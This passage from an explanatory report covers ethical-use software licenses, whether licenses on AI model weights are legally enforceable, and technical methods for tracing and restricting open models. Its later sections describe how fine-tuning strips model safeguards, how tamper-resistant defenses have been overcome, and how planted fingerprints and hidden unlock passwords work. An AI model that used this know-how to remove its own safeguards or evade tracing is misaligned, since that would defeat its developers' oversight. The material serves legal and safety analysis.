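The clause lasted less than two days. Daniel Stockman, who had been Lerna's only active core developer for the previous year, had supported the change but then restored the MIT license. In an apology quoted in Changelog's *Lerna license change, a follow up*, he called the clause "unenforceable" and its impact "almost 100% negative". He also removed Kyle from the project, citing earlier violations of its code of conduct. In Vice's *Open Source Devs Reverse Decision to Block ICE Contractors From Using Software*, Stockman described ICE as "monstrous" but argued that a license change would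 not hurt the agency or its contractors.

That was probably true, because the companies could have kept using the last version under the old license. In *Open Source Project Closes as a Political Protest on Immigration, then Re-Opens*, Meeker (2018) points out that contributors could not use copyright to withdraw code they had already released under the MIT license. In TechnoLlama's *Fake GNUs keep politics out of open source software licences*, the law academic Andrés Guadamuz adds that anyone could have copied the project and continued it without the clause. Kyle has also written a separate license, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MIT with Jamie Kyle Restrictions*, that gives a reason for each exclusion. Amazon's entry cites its treatment of workers and its work for ICE.

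### The Hippocratic License

The most sustained attempt to forbid harmful uses through a software license began in September 2019. Seth Vargo, a former employee of the software company Chef, had removed some code from public view after learning that Chef had a contract with ICE. The episode suggested to the developer Coraline Ada Ehmke that people who write software have too little say in how others use it. Ehmke wrote the Hippocratic License, which forbids using software to violate human rights. Hunter (2020) reports in *Is Your Open-Source Code Fueling Human Rights Abuses?* that Ehmke meant the first version as a "lightning rod" for debate and did not expect projects to adopt it unchanged.

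Some software projects adopted the license. Third Bit's *First Do No Harm* (2019) announced that TidyBlocks, a programming tool, had done so in October 2019. The testing library vcr, on which more than 15,000 other code repositories depended, followed in early 2020. The web animation library animate.css also adopted it, but when a user noticed that the main JavaScript package site still listed the old license, a maintainer replied in *The license on NPM is still listed as MIT* that people were free to use that version.

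In Sonar's *Evaluating an ethical license for corporate use* (2020), an attorney whose company relied on vcr predicted that the vast majority of users would never notice the license change. More careful companies would check the license against an approved list, fail to find it there and stay on the last MIT version. The very few that read the terms would find that an early version banned harm to the "economic well-being" of others, which ordinary competition causes. Version 2.0 fixed some of the flaws, but it let a licensor end the license based on an unproven allegation. The attorney sympathized with the license's goals but still told the company's developers to keep the MIT version.

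The license changed in response to such complaints. By version 2.1, it sent disputes to arbitration, partly because Ehmke thought corporations have every advantage in court. Version 3.0, from October 2021, gives victims of human rights abuses the right to bring their own claims. In theory, this helps with detection because victims know about the harm even when the developer does not, but they may not know what software the abuser was running. The Organization for Ethical Source, which publishes the license, considers it enforceable but says nobody can be certain until a court tests it. The organization's legal partner offers adopters free advice but not representation in court.

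### The dispute over deterring the careful

The main practical objection to these clauses is that they burden only well-meaning users. A reader called bronson, commenting on LWN's *Apache and the JSON license* (2016), argued that people who do evil ignore licenses, so the JSON clause was "only toxic to the good guys". The attorney writing for Sonar made a similar point about the Hippocratic License, arguing that an aggressive company will exploit any ambiguity in it, while a scrupulous nonprofit will try to respect its spirit and may decide that it cannot use the software.

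Kevin Fleming of Bloomberg, which sells software to banks, said banks would never sign a promise not to do anything the United Nations would call a human rights violation. Even banks with no intention of committing one could not take the legal risk, Fleming said. Ehmke replied that she did not want a bank as a user if it was too scared to make that promise.

The record mostly supports the critics. The only organizations known to have avoided these clauses or asked for permission were careful ones, such as Debian, which nobody had accused of harmful uses. This is partly because an abusive company that switched programs to avoid a clause would not announce it. But such a company could usually have found another program or used an older copy of the same one.

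Perens objects to using one sentence of a license to do the work of criminal and civil law. People disagree about what counts as harm, and many of those who commit the worst abuses are governments or others whom copyright law cannot reach. He would rather help Ehmke lobby for better laws. Ehmke told Hunter that the license targets extreme cases, on which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already records broad agreement, and that the first open-source licenses were also untested. Those licenses are a weaker precedent than this suggests, because the terms that courts later upheld concerned distribution rather than use.

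The better defense of these clauses is that, whether or not courts enforce them, a license lets its authors state publicly what they refuse to support, and may in time change what other developers expect. When the Open Source Initiative objected that the license was not open source, Ehmke answered, in a post that It's FOSS quotes, "That's not a license problem. That's an Open Source™ problem." Third Bit's *Thoughts on the Hippocratic License* (2022) argues that people take the world they first encounter as normal and forget that somebody had to build it.

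A developer's refusal can work, as Chef found in 2019. Chef (2019) told its employees that day that Vargo's deletion had disrupted some customers' systems. The Seattle Globalist's *Seattle tech firm to end ICE contracts after developer deletes code* reports that the company restored service with older copies of the code. Its chief executive at first defended working with the government, but within days he announced that Chef would not renew its contracts with ICE and the border agency, and would give charities an amount equal to that year's revenue from them. Many employees had already urged the company to take a position, so Vargo may not deserve all the credit. Vargo relied on disruption and publicity, not a license clause, and Chef still had the code.

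The movement had substantial support but fell short of a majority in the Open Source Initiative's board election. In a Twitter poll by Tobie Langel, one of the movement's leaders, 51% of more than 1,200 respondents favored adding a human rights clause to the MIT license, though people who follow an activist are not a random sample of developers. Ehmke and Langel both ran for the board in March 2020. Together they had the support of 35% of voters, and neither won a seat.

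## Whether a license on model weights is legally binding

The publisher of an AI model may not own a copyright in its weights the way a programmer owns the copyright in code. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found no settled precedent on whether copyright covers weights and described coverage as unlikely. If copyright does not cover weights, a licensor cannot use the argument that worked in Jacobsen, that someone who broke the terms was copying without permission.

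The most detailed case against these licenses is *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. When they wrote, AI companies had suspended accounts for breaking their terms, but none had sued for damages or an injunction, though they had many potential defendants. Stable Diffusion's license, for example, bans content that harasses people, but many users had made sexual images of real people with the model. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used altered open models to make such images, but no developer did.

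### Copyright in the weights

US copyright protects only works with a human author. According to *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026), the Supreme Court left that rule in place in March 2026 when it declined to hear Thaler v. Perlmutter, a case about a machine-made picture.

The Copyright Office applies the human authorship rule to people who type prompts into image generators. It compares a prompt to "instructions to a commissioned artist", because the user says what the picture should show and the machine determines how it is depicted. Henderson and Lemley think training a model is much the same. A developer chooses the data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of weights, and nobody decides that a particular weight should be 0.1 rather than 1.2. A developer who wants a model to express certain political views collects texts that express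 them and trains the model until its answers shift. Henderson and Lemley consider that at least as indirect as writing a prompt.

Weights might not qualify for copyright even if they had a human author. The Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", and weights are arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output. The obvious objection is that copyright covers compiled software, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though it also does a job and people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that compiled code, unlike weights, is a translation of something a programmer wrote.

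Developers make some creative choices, such as which documents to include and what a good answer looks like. US law can protect a selection of material if the selection is creative enough. Henderson and Lemley accept that deliberate, individual filtering decisions might qualify, but don't think that taking everything available on the internet does. Rights in a dataset would not automatically extend to the model, because a derivative work has to be substantially similar to the original. Wolters Kluwer's legal blog post *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* allows that high-level control over training could make someone an author, but finds the objection about function harder to overcome. The argument from creative choice is probably strongest for a small model trained on examples that its developer wrote. It is weaker for the general-purpose models that Meta and Google publish.

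A developer could also train a model to memorize text the developer owns, then claim that the weights are a compressed copy of it. Henderson and Lemley call this technically dubious. The claim would also be awkward in court, because authors who sue AI companies allege that models store copies of their works.

The software that developers ship with the weights is a safer basis for a copyright claim, because people wrote it. But the weights are the valuable part, and users can run them with other software.

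### Contract claims and preemption

A licensor without copyright in the weights can still sue for breach of contract if the user agreed to the license. US courts generally enforce terms that a user had to click to accept. The Ninth Circuit does not enforce terms that are merely posted on a website, but it sometimes enforces terms presented in a notice beside a sign-in button. The official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion require a click, so anyone who gets the weights there has probably agreed to the license.

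Contract law is state law, so a licensor also faces the problem of preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims equivalent to copyright. The rule reaches some material that copyright does not protect, because it stops states from helping companies restrict material that Congress left free for everyone to copy. If weights are too mechanical for copyright but close enough to a copyrightable work to trigger preemption, a developer could have no copyright claim and also lose any contract claim equivalent to one.

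US courts disagree about when federal copyright law preempts contract claims. Most ask whether the state claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from copyright infringement. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), a case about a license that banned commercial use of a database, the Seventh Circuit held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. Courts that follow ProCD almost never find a contract claim preempted.

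The Second Circuit took a different view in ML Genius v. Google (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, and it accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics. The court rejected the claim because Genius was using a contract to control copying, which is governed by copyright law. Henderson and Lemley say the Sixth Circuit, and perhaps the Ninth, takes the same view. The Ninth Circuit matters most here because it covers California, where Meta and Google have their headquarters.

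Judge William Alsup, of a federal court in California, went further in X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024). X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data under its terms of use for collecting and selling public posts, although the posts belong to the users who wrote them. Alsup ruled that X was trying to set up a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had enacted. He applied conflict preemption, under which a state-law claim fails if it obstructs the purposes of a federal statute, and an extra element does not necessarily save it. His opinion does not bind other courts, but Henderson and Lemley think it could decide many AI cases if other courts adopt it.

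Henderson and Lemley expect terms that stop users from building competing models to be the least likely to be enforceable, because these come closest to creating a new copyright. Courts usually uphold a promise to pay, so a license that charges larger companies is more likely to be enforceable.

Bans on harmful uses also have a fair chance of being enforceable. A ban on impersonating real people protects privacy, and a ban on writing malicious code protects public safety, neither of which is the purpose of copyright. Specific terms should be easier to enforce than vague ones, and terms about copying should be the hardest to enforce. Midjourney, which runs a hosted image generator, once warned users that if they infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Henderson and Lemley doubt that a court would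 allow such a claim.

This partly makes up for what licensors lost in MDY. A ban on surveillance is hard to enforce through copyright because it has nothing to do with copying, but for the same reason a contract claim over it should have a better chance of surviving preemption. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) makes a related point about websites that forbid AI training, which may still have a contract claim even if courts decide that the training is fair use.

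A company that gives a model away may recover little through a contract claim, because it loses little money when someone uses the model for surveillance. It could still ask a court to order the user to stop.

Developers also have reasons not to bring a test case. Many trained their models on text from other people's websites, in some cases possibly against those sites' terms. A developer that demands strict enforcement of its own terms helps the websites that want to sue it. If the developer loses, other courts may adopt Alsup's approach. These risks lower the chance of enforcement in the compliance inequality, even where the licensor has a good claim.

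### Hacking laws, trade secrets and database rights

Other US laws add little to a developer's ability to enforce use restrictions. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking, and companies used to invoke it against people who broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court narrowed it in Van Buren v. United States (2021), which held that people with lawful access to a computer system do not break this law just by using that access for a forbidden purpose. Some scholars argue that removing a model's refusals could still count as unauthorized access to the part of the model that the refusals block. Henderson and Lemley call that a stretch, because a developer who publishes the weights has already given the user access to all of them.

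The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, but openly published weights have no lock. In 2024, the Copyright Office also took the position that getting around a model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning, is not circumvention under the act.

Another part of the DMCA, Section 1202, restricts removing information such as the owner's name and the license terms from a work. It protects only copyrighted works, so it could apply to someone who reposts a model without its license only if the model is copyrighted. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected an attempt to expand Section 1202.

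Trade secret law, which does not depend on copyright, can protect weights while a developer keeps them secret or shares them with partners under a confidentiality agreement. A partner who leaked them could face a claim. But once the developer releases the weights to the public under a license, they are no longer secret, and trade secret law no longer protects them.

The European Union's database right could give model weights stronger protection. The EU's 1996 database directive protects a company or individual that invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database. Wolters Kluwer argues that weights could qualify as a database. The directive's definition mentions numbers, and the EU's top court has read it broadly enough to cover a topographical map.

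The investment requirement is harder to meet. The court counts money spent on collecting existing material but not on creating new material, and training appears to create the weights. The blog post argues that weights represent information that was already in the training data, so training is a way of organizing it. A court could accept this, but it would have to treat one of the most expensive steps in making a model as merely organizing existing information.

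If the argument succeeded, the right would last 15 years and apply even to people who had never accepted the license. It could also cover modified versions that still contain a substantial part of the original. But the right would cover extracting and reusing the weights, so a licensor might still struggle to use it to enforce a ban on surveillance. Only companies and individuals based in the EU can hold the right, which excludes Meta and Google. The French developer Mistral might benefit, but its prominent models had no use restrictions in mid-2025.

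### Three users of the same model

Whether a license binds a user can depend on where the user gets the model. Suppose a US company publishes weights under a license that bans surveillance and requires anyone who passes on the model to pass on the ban. Firm A downloads the weights from the company's page and clicks to accept the license. Firm B gets a copy from a mirror site that has dropped the license, and sells online access to the model to customers, including Firm C. All three firms use the model to track people.

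| User | If copyright covers the weights | If it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: accepted the license | Contract claim for any provable loss. Copyright claim only if the license ties permission to copy to the purpose | Contract claim for any provable loss, if it survives preemption |
| B: copied from a mirror | Copyright claim for copying without permission, with a possible injunction and damages | Probably no claim against B. Possible contract claim against whoever posted the copy |
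| C: uses B's service | Probably no direct claim. An injunction against B would cut off C's access | Probably no claim. B can close C's account if B wants to |

If copyright covers the weights, someone who copies them without accepting the license is in more legal trouble than someone who accepts it and then breaks a use restriction. The person who accepted had permission to copy the file, so after MDY v. Blizzard the licensor probably has only a contract claim against them. The other person had no permission, so they must either admit to copying without a license or try to rely on the license, which means accepting the same restriction. Open-source licenses bind people who never agreed to them in this way, but only because someone owns the copyright in the code.

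If copyright does not protect the weights, someone who downloads a reposted copy without agreeing to the license can ignore it, because a contract binds only the people who made it. The licensor might sue the person who posted the copy, if that person had accepted the license and broke it by dropping the use restriction. But that person may have little money, and suing them would not stop the downloader. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly repost models with the license changed or missing, so this situation is common.

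C never receives the weights, so it copies nothing that the licensor might own. The same distinction came up in a British lawsuit over Stable Diffusion, where only the downloadable version brought weights into the UK, while the web version ran on servers abroad (Taylor Wessing, 2026). C's contract is with B. If B's terms ban surveillance, B can enforce them, but B is unlikely to do so while breaking the same rule. The licensor could try to claim rights under the contract between B and C, much as the Software Freedom Conservancy, as a TV buyer, claims rights under the GPL, but only if B had written the ban into that contract.

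Even so, a company would be unwise to ignore a license on weights, because it cannot know which court will hear a case or how that court will rule on copyright. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026), Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, says that unfamiliar, restrictive and unclear model licenses create "a degree of legal risk that does not exist" with a real open-source license. That risk matters more to a large company with a legal department than to an anonymous user, so the uncertainty is likely to deter the same careful users who avoided the JSON license.

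### What Getty and GEMA decided

Several copyright rulings from 2025 and 2026 address whether model weights contain copies of the works that the developer used for training, not who owns the weights.

In November 2025, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI had infringed its copyright by bringing Stable Diffusion into the UK. Getty had to show that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The judge found that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" and do not store one (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). The judge gave Getty permission to appeal because no court had considered the point before (The National Archives, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the Court of Appeal was to hear the case in 2026.

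Within days of the London ruling, a Munich court reached the opposite conclusion in GEMA v. OpenAI. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued over the lyrics of well-known songs by nine German writers. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the court found two OpenAI models had memorized the lyrics. The court treated the memorization as copying even though the lyrics existed in the weights only as probability values.

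On July 31, 2026, the same court ruled against Suno, which makes an AI music generator, over six songs. The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which lose some detail but still contain the picture or song, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). When Reed Smith (2026) reported on the ruling, OpenAI's case was under appeal and Suno could still appeal.

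The question is also open under US law. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that the Copyright Act defines a copy as an object from which someone can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with a machine. Weights could meet that definition if they reliably reproduce a song.

None of this settles whether the developer owns the weights. If the weights contain a song, the rights in the song still belong to whoever held them before, and even if they don't, the developer is not necessarily the author of the weights. The London judge described the weights as purely the product of patterns and features learned in training. That description slightly supports doubts that weights have a human author, though the judge was not deciding that question.

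The GEMA rulings could also weaken a license because a developer cannot give permission to copy somebody else's song. A German user who followed every term of a model's license might still infringe the songwriter's copyright by copying the weights.

### Statutes that rely on license terms

Policymakers have sometimes treated these licenses as more dependable than they are. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked how open models might affect people's rights and safety. In its reply, Meta cited its acceptable use policy for Llama 2, which banned specific high-risk uses. The NTIA then discussed in its report having a government body approve model licenses before developers release the weights.

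California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires AI providers to put hidden markers in the content their systems generate, so that others can identify it. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee, by contract, to preserve the system's ability to add the markers. Under the Act as passed, a provider must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed that ability. The licensee must then stop using the system.

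Revoking the license works well for a hosted model, because the provider can close the account, but it does not remove weights that have already been downloaded. The Act does help with the ownership problem, because the duty to stop comes from the statute and does not depend on copyright in the weights. But the duty applies to licensees, and Firm B could argue that it never became one. The 96-hour deadline also starts only when the provider discovers a violation, which it may never do.

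Henderson and Lemley would prefer lawmakers to ban harmful uses directly instead of relying on companies' terms. They acknowledge that the First Amendment may prevent US lawmakers from banning some hate speech and disinformation that a private license could forbid.

While California requires a restriction in the license, the EU's AI Act favors licenses with few restrictions. It exempts some open-source models from certain documentation duties, but their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. inno3's *open source and ai what are we really talking about* quotes the definition of an open-source model, under which the license must allow "access, use, modification and distribution of the model". The developer must also publish the weights and other information about the model.

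A license that forbids many uses may not meet that definition. Meta's terms for the Llama 4 models that handle images fit it especially poorly, because they deny people living in the EU permission to download the weights. The exemption depends on the license's terms, whether or not a court would enforce them, so a developer could lose the exemption over a ban that has no legal force.

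## Tracing models and building limits into them

Even a licensor with a strong legal claim first has to find out that someone is running its model and using it in a way the license forbids. Researchers have become fairly good at identifying models, at least when they can inspect the weights, but they have made much less progress on finding out what people use the models for.

### Fingerprinting

A model's fingerprint is a set of measurements that its modified copies share and unrelated models do not. In *SoK*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe fingerprinting as two steps. The licensor extracts a compact summary from its own model, then checks whether the suspect model yields a similar one. If the similarity passes a threshold, the licensor declares a match. A lower threshold catches more copies but flags more unrelated models, so researchers often report how many copies a method catches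 when it flags 1% of unrelated models.

Tracing works much better when the licensor can see the suspect model's weights. Models trained separately have very different weights, even if they behave alike, while fine-tuning leaves much of the original pattern in place. Shao and colleagues tested eight methods on 149 models, including fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the two best methods, which used the weights directly, identified 94% and 99% of the copies. Methods based only on a service's answers to questions identified between 23% and 36%.

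According to Shao and colleagues, fingerprinting helped show that a student group at Stanford had plagiarized a model called MiniCPM. Several studies have also suggested that a well-known open model was built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

Models are still hard to trace when they run as hosted services. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sends a few programming questions to the original model and the suspected copy, then sends the same questions with small typos. It compares how the answers change, because a copy should react to each typo much as the original does. The method needs 200 answers from each model. On the benchmark that Shao and colleagues built, it caught 40% of copies, more than the other methods of its kind.

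A licensor can do better by planting a fingerprint before release. Older methods teach a model to give secret replies to a few secret questions, but fine-tuning often erases those replies. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to leave a faint statistical signal whenever they answer in French. A secret key marks some of the possible next words as "green", and the model learns to pick green words slightly more often. To test a suspect service, the licensor sends it 1,000 questions in French, for roughly 20 cents, and counts the green words in the answers.

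The number of questions matters because a weak signal becomes clear in a large sample. Leaving out a small correction, the test score is

*z = (observed green share − expected share) ÷ √(expected share × (1 − expected share) ÷ number of words)*

Suppose that 25% of words would be green by chance, and that fine-tuning has weakened the signal until only 27% are. The score for one 200-word answer is about 0.65, well below the 2.33 needed to keep false alarms at 1%. The score for a thousand such answers taken together is about 20.7.

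Gloaguen and colleagues detected their fingerprint after every kind of fine-tuning they tried, including training on French conversations. They found no false matches on the three unmarked models. Two older methods failed most of the same fine-tuning tests. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that a different planted fingerprint survived better. Nearly all the larger models kept it after fine-tuning and small models kept it less reliably, though the test used only ten marked copies of each model.

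A planted fingerprint can't help with models that are already public. A service that learns which topic carries the signal can also refuse questions about it. A dishonest company could plant a fingerprint in somebody else's model and claim the model as its own. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) warn in *SELF* that existing fingerprinting methods are vulnerable to false claims. Gloaguen and colleagues accept that proving ownership would take more evidence, such as computing logs and records of the training data.

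### Watermarks in the output

An output watermark is a hidden signal in the text or images that a model produces. It could let a licensor trace a fake news article to a model without knowing which service generated it. A provider of hosted models can add the signal while generating the text. But Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that people who download a model control how it generates text and can switch the watermark off. The developer therefore has to build the watermark into the weights, but none of the methods they tested survived all the common ways of modifying a model.

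Newer results are better but uneven. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, found that fine-tuning a watermarked model on a subject cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% on that subject and to 28–40% on other subjects. Merging models by combining their weights can also weaken the watermark. Scharff and colleagues simulated merging while training the watermark, which raised later detection by an average of 25 percentage points with one common merging technique.

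*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) tested four watermarks after training a model to follow instructions, one of the most common changes people make to models. Detection was between 78% and 100% on text resembling news articles, but between 9% and 71% on answers to instructions. The lower range matters more for licensing, since most people use these models by giving them instructions.

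Watermarks of this kind are less durable than the French fingerprint mainly because the licensor may have too little text to detect them. A licensor testing a service can keep asking questions until the signal is clear, which is not possible with a suspicious 200-word article.

The OpenStamp watermark also requires the developer to keep the original weights private, because its detector compares how likely the text is under the marked model and under the original. The typical score for unmarked text varies with who or what wrote it, so a given score does not correspond to a fixed chance of error. That would be a problem for a licensor who has to tell a court how likely a false match is.

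### How many matches would be wrong

Even an accurate test can produce many false accusations if few of the services it checks run the model. Suppose a licensor checks 10,000 online services, of which 200 run its model. The test detects 99% of those 200 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Match | No match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 services running the model | 198 | 2 |
| 9,800 other services | 98 | 9,702 |

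Of the licensor's 296 matches, 98 are wrong, so a third of its accusations would be false. The 99% detection rate is also optimistic, because the method that achieved it reads the model's weights, which an online service does not reveal. At the 40% rate that Han and colleagues reached, the licensor would find about 80 real users and still have 98 false matches, so more than half of its accusations would be wrong.

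A match is more likely to be correct if the licensor tests only services it has reason to suspect. If half of 200 suspected services run the model, a test that detects 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others gives 99 true matches and one false one. Most research on fingerprinting does not explain how the licensor would draw up that list of suspects. A second test would also help, as long as it does not make the same mistakes as the first.

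Some mistakes would probably recur, because unrelated models can behave alike. In *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025), a model from a different company, Mistral, scored 0.20 on one fingerprint for Llama, while Guanaco, a fine-tuned Llama, scored only 0.14. Any threshold low enough to catch Guanaco would also have flagged the Mistral model.

A false accusation can damage the accused company's reputation and leave it with legal fees, and may embarrass the licensor. *LiteGuard* (2026) therefore treats a match as a reason to investigate further, not as a verdict. *DistDNA* (2026) argues that a claim of license violation needs more evidence than similar answers, and that the accused should have a way to contest it. A wrong match is more likely when the true source is missing from the models being compared.

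### A match does not reveal the purpose

A licensor can learn from a correct fingerprint match which model an organization runs, but not whether the organization has broken a ban on surveillance, because that depends on how it uses the model. For example, a hospital that summarizes patient notes and a police force that tracks protesters may run identical copies with identical fingerprints.

For some license terms, identifying the model and the company using it is nearly enough to show a breach. If a license requires attribution or charges companies above a certain revenue, the licensor can follow up a fingerprint match by checking the company's website or accounts. The same goes for Meta's exclusion of companies based in the European Union from some Llama 4 models. Fingerprinting is therefore better suited to protecting a licensor's income than to enforcing its bans on harmful uses.

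A watermark can reveal more if the output itself breaks the license, as with a fabricated news story. But everyone who downloads the model gets the same watermark, so it does not identify who generated the story. A developer could give each recipient a differently marked copy, but only by controlling who downloads the model.

McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking whether users obey these licenses "severely lacking". Software companies can scan code for components under a particular license, review it by hand or rely on reports from the community. Scanning may find a restricted model inside a product but is less likely to show how customers use the product. McDuff and colleagues suggest more public places to report violations, which would especially help academics and small organizations that cannot monitor their own models.

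In practice, licensors and the public have often learned about questionable uses without any of these tools:

- **Leaked identifiers.** A model name that someone forgot to hide can reveal what a product runs on, as happened to the coding company Cursor.
- **The user's own publications.** Researchers linked to the Chinese military described ChatBIT, a tool they had built on Llama, in a paper.
- **Journalists.** Reporters brought the ChatBIT paper to wide attention.
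- **Complaints.** Victims of harassment or sexual deepfakes can report the images they find.

These channels mostly catch people who sell a product, publish research or harm someone who can complain.

Private offline use usually escapes all of these tracing methods. Investigators have no service to query and no file to inspect, and if the user keeps the output private, they have no watermarked text to find. The site that supplied the model may have a record of the download, but that does not show how the model was used, and the user may have copied the file from somebody else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers generally cannot monitor open-weight models centrally. The chance of detection in the compliance inequality is then close to zero unless an insider talks. Many military and intelligence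 users would work privately and offline anyway, for secrecy.

### Training a model to resist misuse

Since developers can't watch users, some try to make the model incapable of the forbidden task. McDuff and colleagues expect more developers to try this because tracking tools are lacking. If it worked, the ban would not depend on detecting violations, going to court or trusting users to comply.

Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model's safeguards survive later changes to its weights. So far it has mostly failed. Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have overcome these defenses with far less effort than the designers claimed was needed, and that longer-lasting defenses tend to damage the model's general abilities. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench*, five with special defenses, and none reliably kept its safeguards. Casper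 and colleagues think enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them harder.

Filtering the training data is more promising for some subjects. A developer removes documents about biological weapons, for example, before training, so that the model never learns the material. This has substantially reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. One filtering system used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best when the developer removes a whole technical field, and to work poorly against general tendencies such as toxic language. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it finds elsewhere.

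Evidence from actual releases is limited, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the real-world effectiveness of such safeguards as a gap in the evidence. It notes that OpenAI used some of these techniques in its open-weight gpt-oss models and reported that even versions retrained for misuse stayed below its threshold for high capability. That result does not show filtering was responsible. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, so the models may not have been capable enough to cross the threshold anyway.

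Even perfect filtering would enforce only a few of the terms in a typical license. A developer can support a ban on designing biological weapons by removing the relevant knowledge. But surveillance relies on summarizing, translating and recognizing names, which are among the main things people want a language model to do. Much military work also relies on common skills, since an army's logistics office needs roughly the same ones as a supermarket's. A developer can't filter out those skills without ruining the model for everyone else.

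### Controlling who can run the model

Other designs limit access. With a gated download, people must identify themselves and accept the license, and sometimes wait for approval, before they get the weights. This gives the licensor a name and a better contract claim, and it may discourage casual misuse. But gating controls only the original download, so one approved user can repost the weights for everyone. Casper and colleagues treat gating as a stage before full release, when the developer can watch for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards or change its plans.

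Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, so a copied file will not run elsewhere. Users would need specialized equipment that many smaller developers could not afford. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to be useful only in niche cases. Another approach keeps part of the model on the developer's server. This slows the model down because the two parts must keep exchanging data. Attackers can also reconstruct the missing part if it is small.

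A developer could also release the model in encrypted form and keep the ability to prepare inputs for it. Current systems can only handle models with tens of millions of weights, while Muse Spark Open has 816 billion.

Locking, splitting or encrypting a model could restore some of the licensor's power to refuse service, but the model would lose what makes it open-weight, because users could no longer run all of it independently. A company willing to accept that could simply host the model. Even with a locked model, the licensor might control who runs it without knowing what they use it for.

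### Why a built-in limit is hard to waive

A licensor can waive a license term with a letter. Crockford waived JSLint's ban on evil uses for IBM without changing the code, and Meta could exempt several governments from its military ban while they used the same Llama files as everyone else. But a limit built into the weights affects everyone who runs the file, including users with a written waiver.

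To exempt one government from a limit built into a model, the developer would have to supply a different version. If it added the safeguards late in training, it might still have an earlier version to provide. If it filtered the training data from the start, it might have to train the model further on the missing material or retrain it entirely. The government would then have to keep the less restricted version secret, because a leak would make it available to the users the limit was meant to stop.

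The developer could instead tell the government to remove the limit itself. But if the government can remove it from the public file, any other organization with similar skills can too, so the limit doesn't stop them. A secret password that unlocks the forbidden ability has much the same problem, because every public copy would still contain the ability.

Hardware locking fits selective exemptions better. The developer could issue a key for the government's chips and refuse one to everybody else, without producing a second model. It would have to decide which governments get keys. A key that works offline may also be hard to revoke if a government later uses the model for something the developer never agreed to.

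## What developers and hosting companies do with the terms

Without a technical lock, a use restriction can influence the next user only if it is passed on with the model and that user sees it. Researchers at Queen's University in Canada tracked AI licenses from Hugging Face to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found that the licenses rarely carry over. Large companies have more reason to read the terms. In 2026 several Chinese developers wrote licenses aimed at those companies, most of which call for payment or attribution.

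### Three audits of license labels

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, started with 9,112 models that had more than 20 likes on Hugging Face. They searched GitHub for Python files that name one of these models, then analyzed the code to confirm that it loads the model. This left about 136,000 repositories (project folders) that use 6,999 models. They used a scanner to identify the licenses in each repository and compared them with the license of the model.

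Of the 362,424 links between a model and a repository, 35.5% broke the study's compatibility rules. In 85% of those conflicts, an application with a permissive license such as MIT used a model with a machine-learning license, a category that includes licenses with use restrictions. Only 0.4% of repositories kept the machine-learning license of the model they used.

The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on the compatibility rules used. It was 1.1% under a compatibility table from an earlier study and 3.2% under the European Commission's table. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the older tables miss a common requirement of machine-learning licenses that applications include the original terms.

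The criticism is fair, but not every conflict is a breach. Much of this code probably contains no weights. It names a model, and the program downloads the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs it. A programmer who puts the MIT license on a few hundred lines of their own code has not necessarily relicensed the model. The case for a breach is stronger if the repository includes a copy of the weights.

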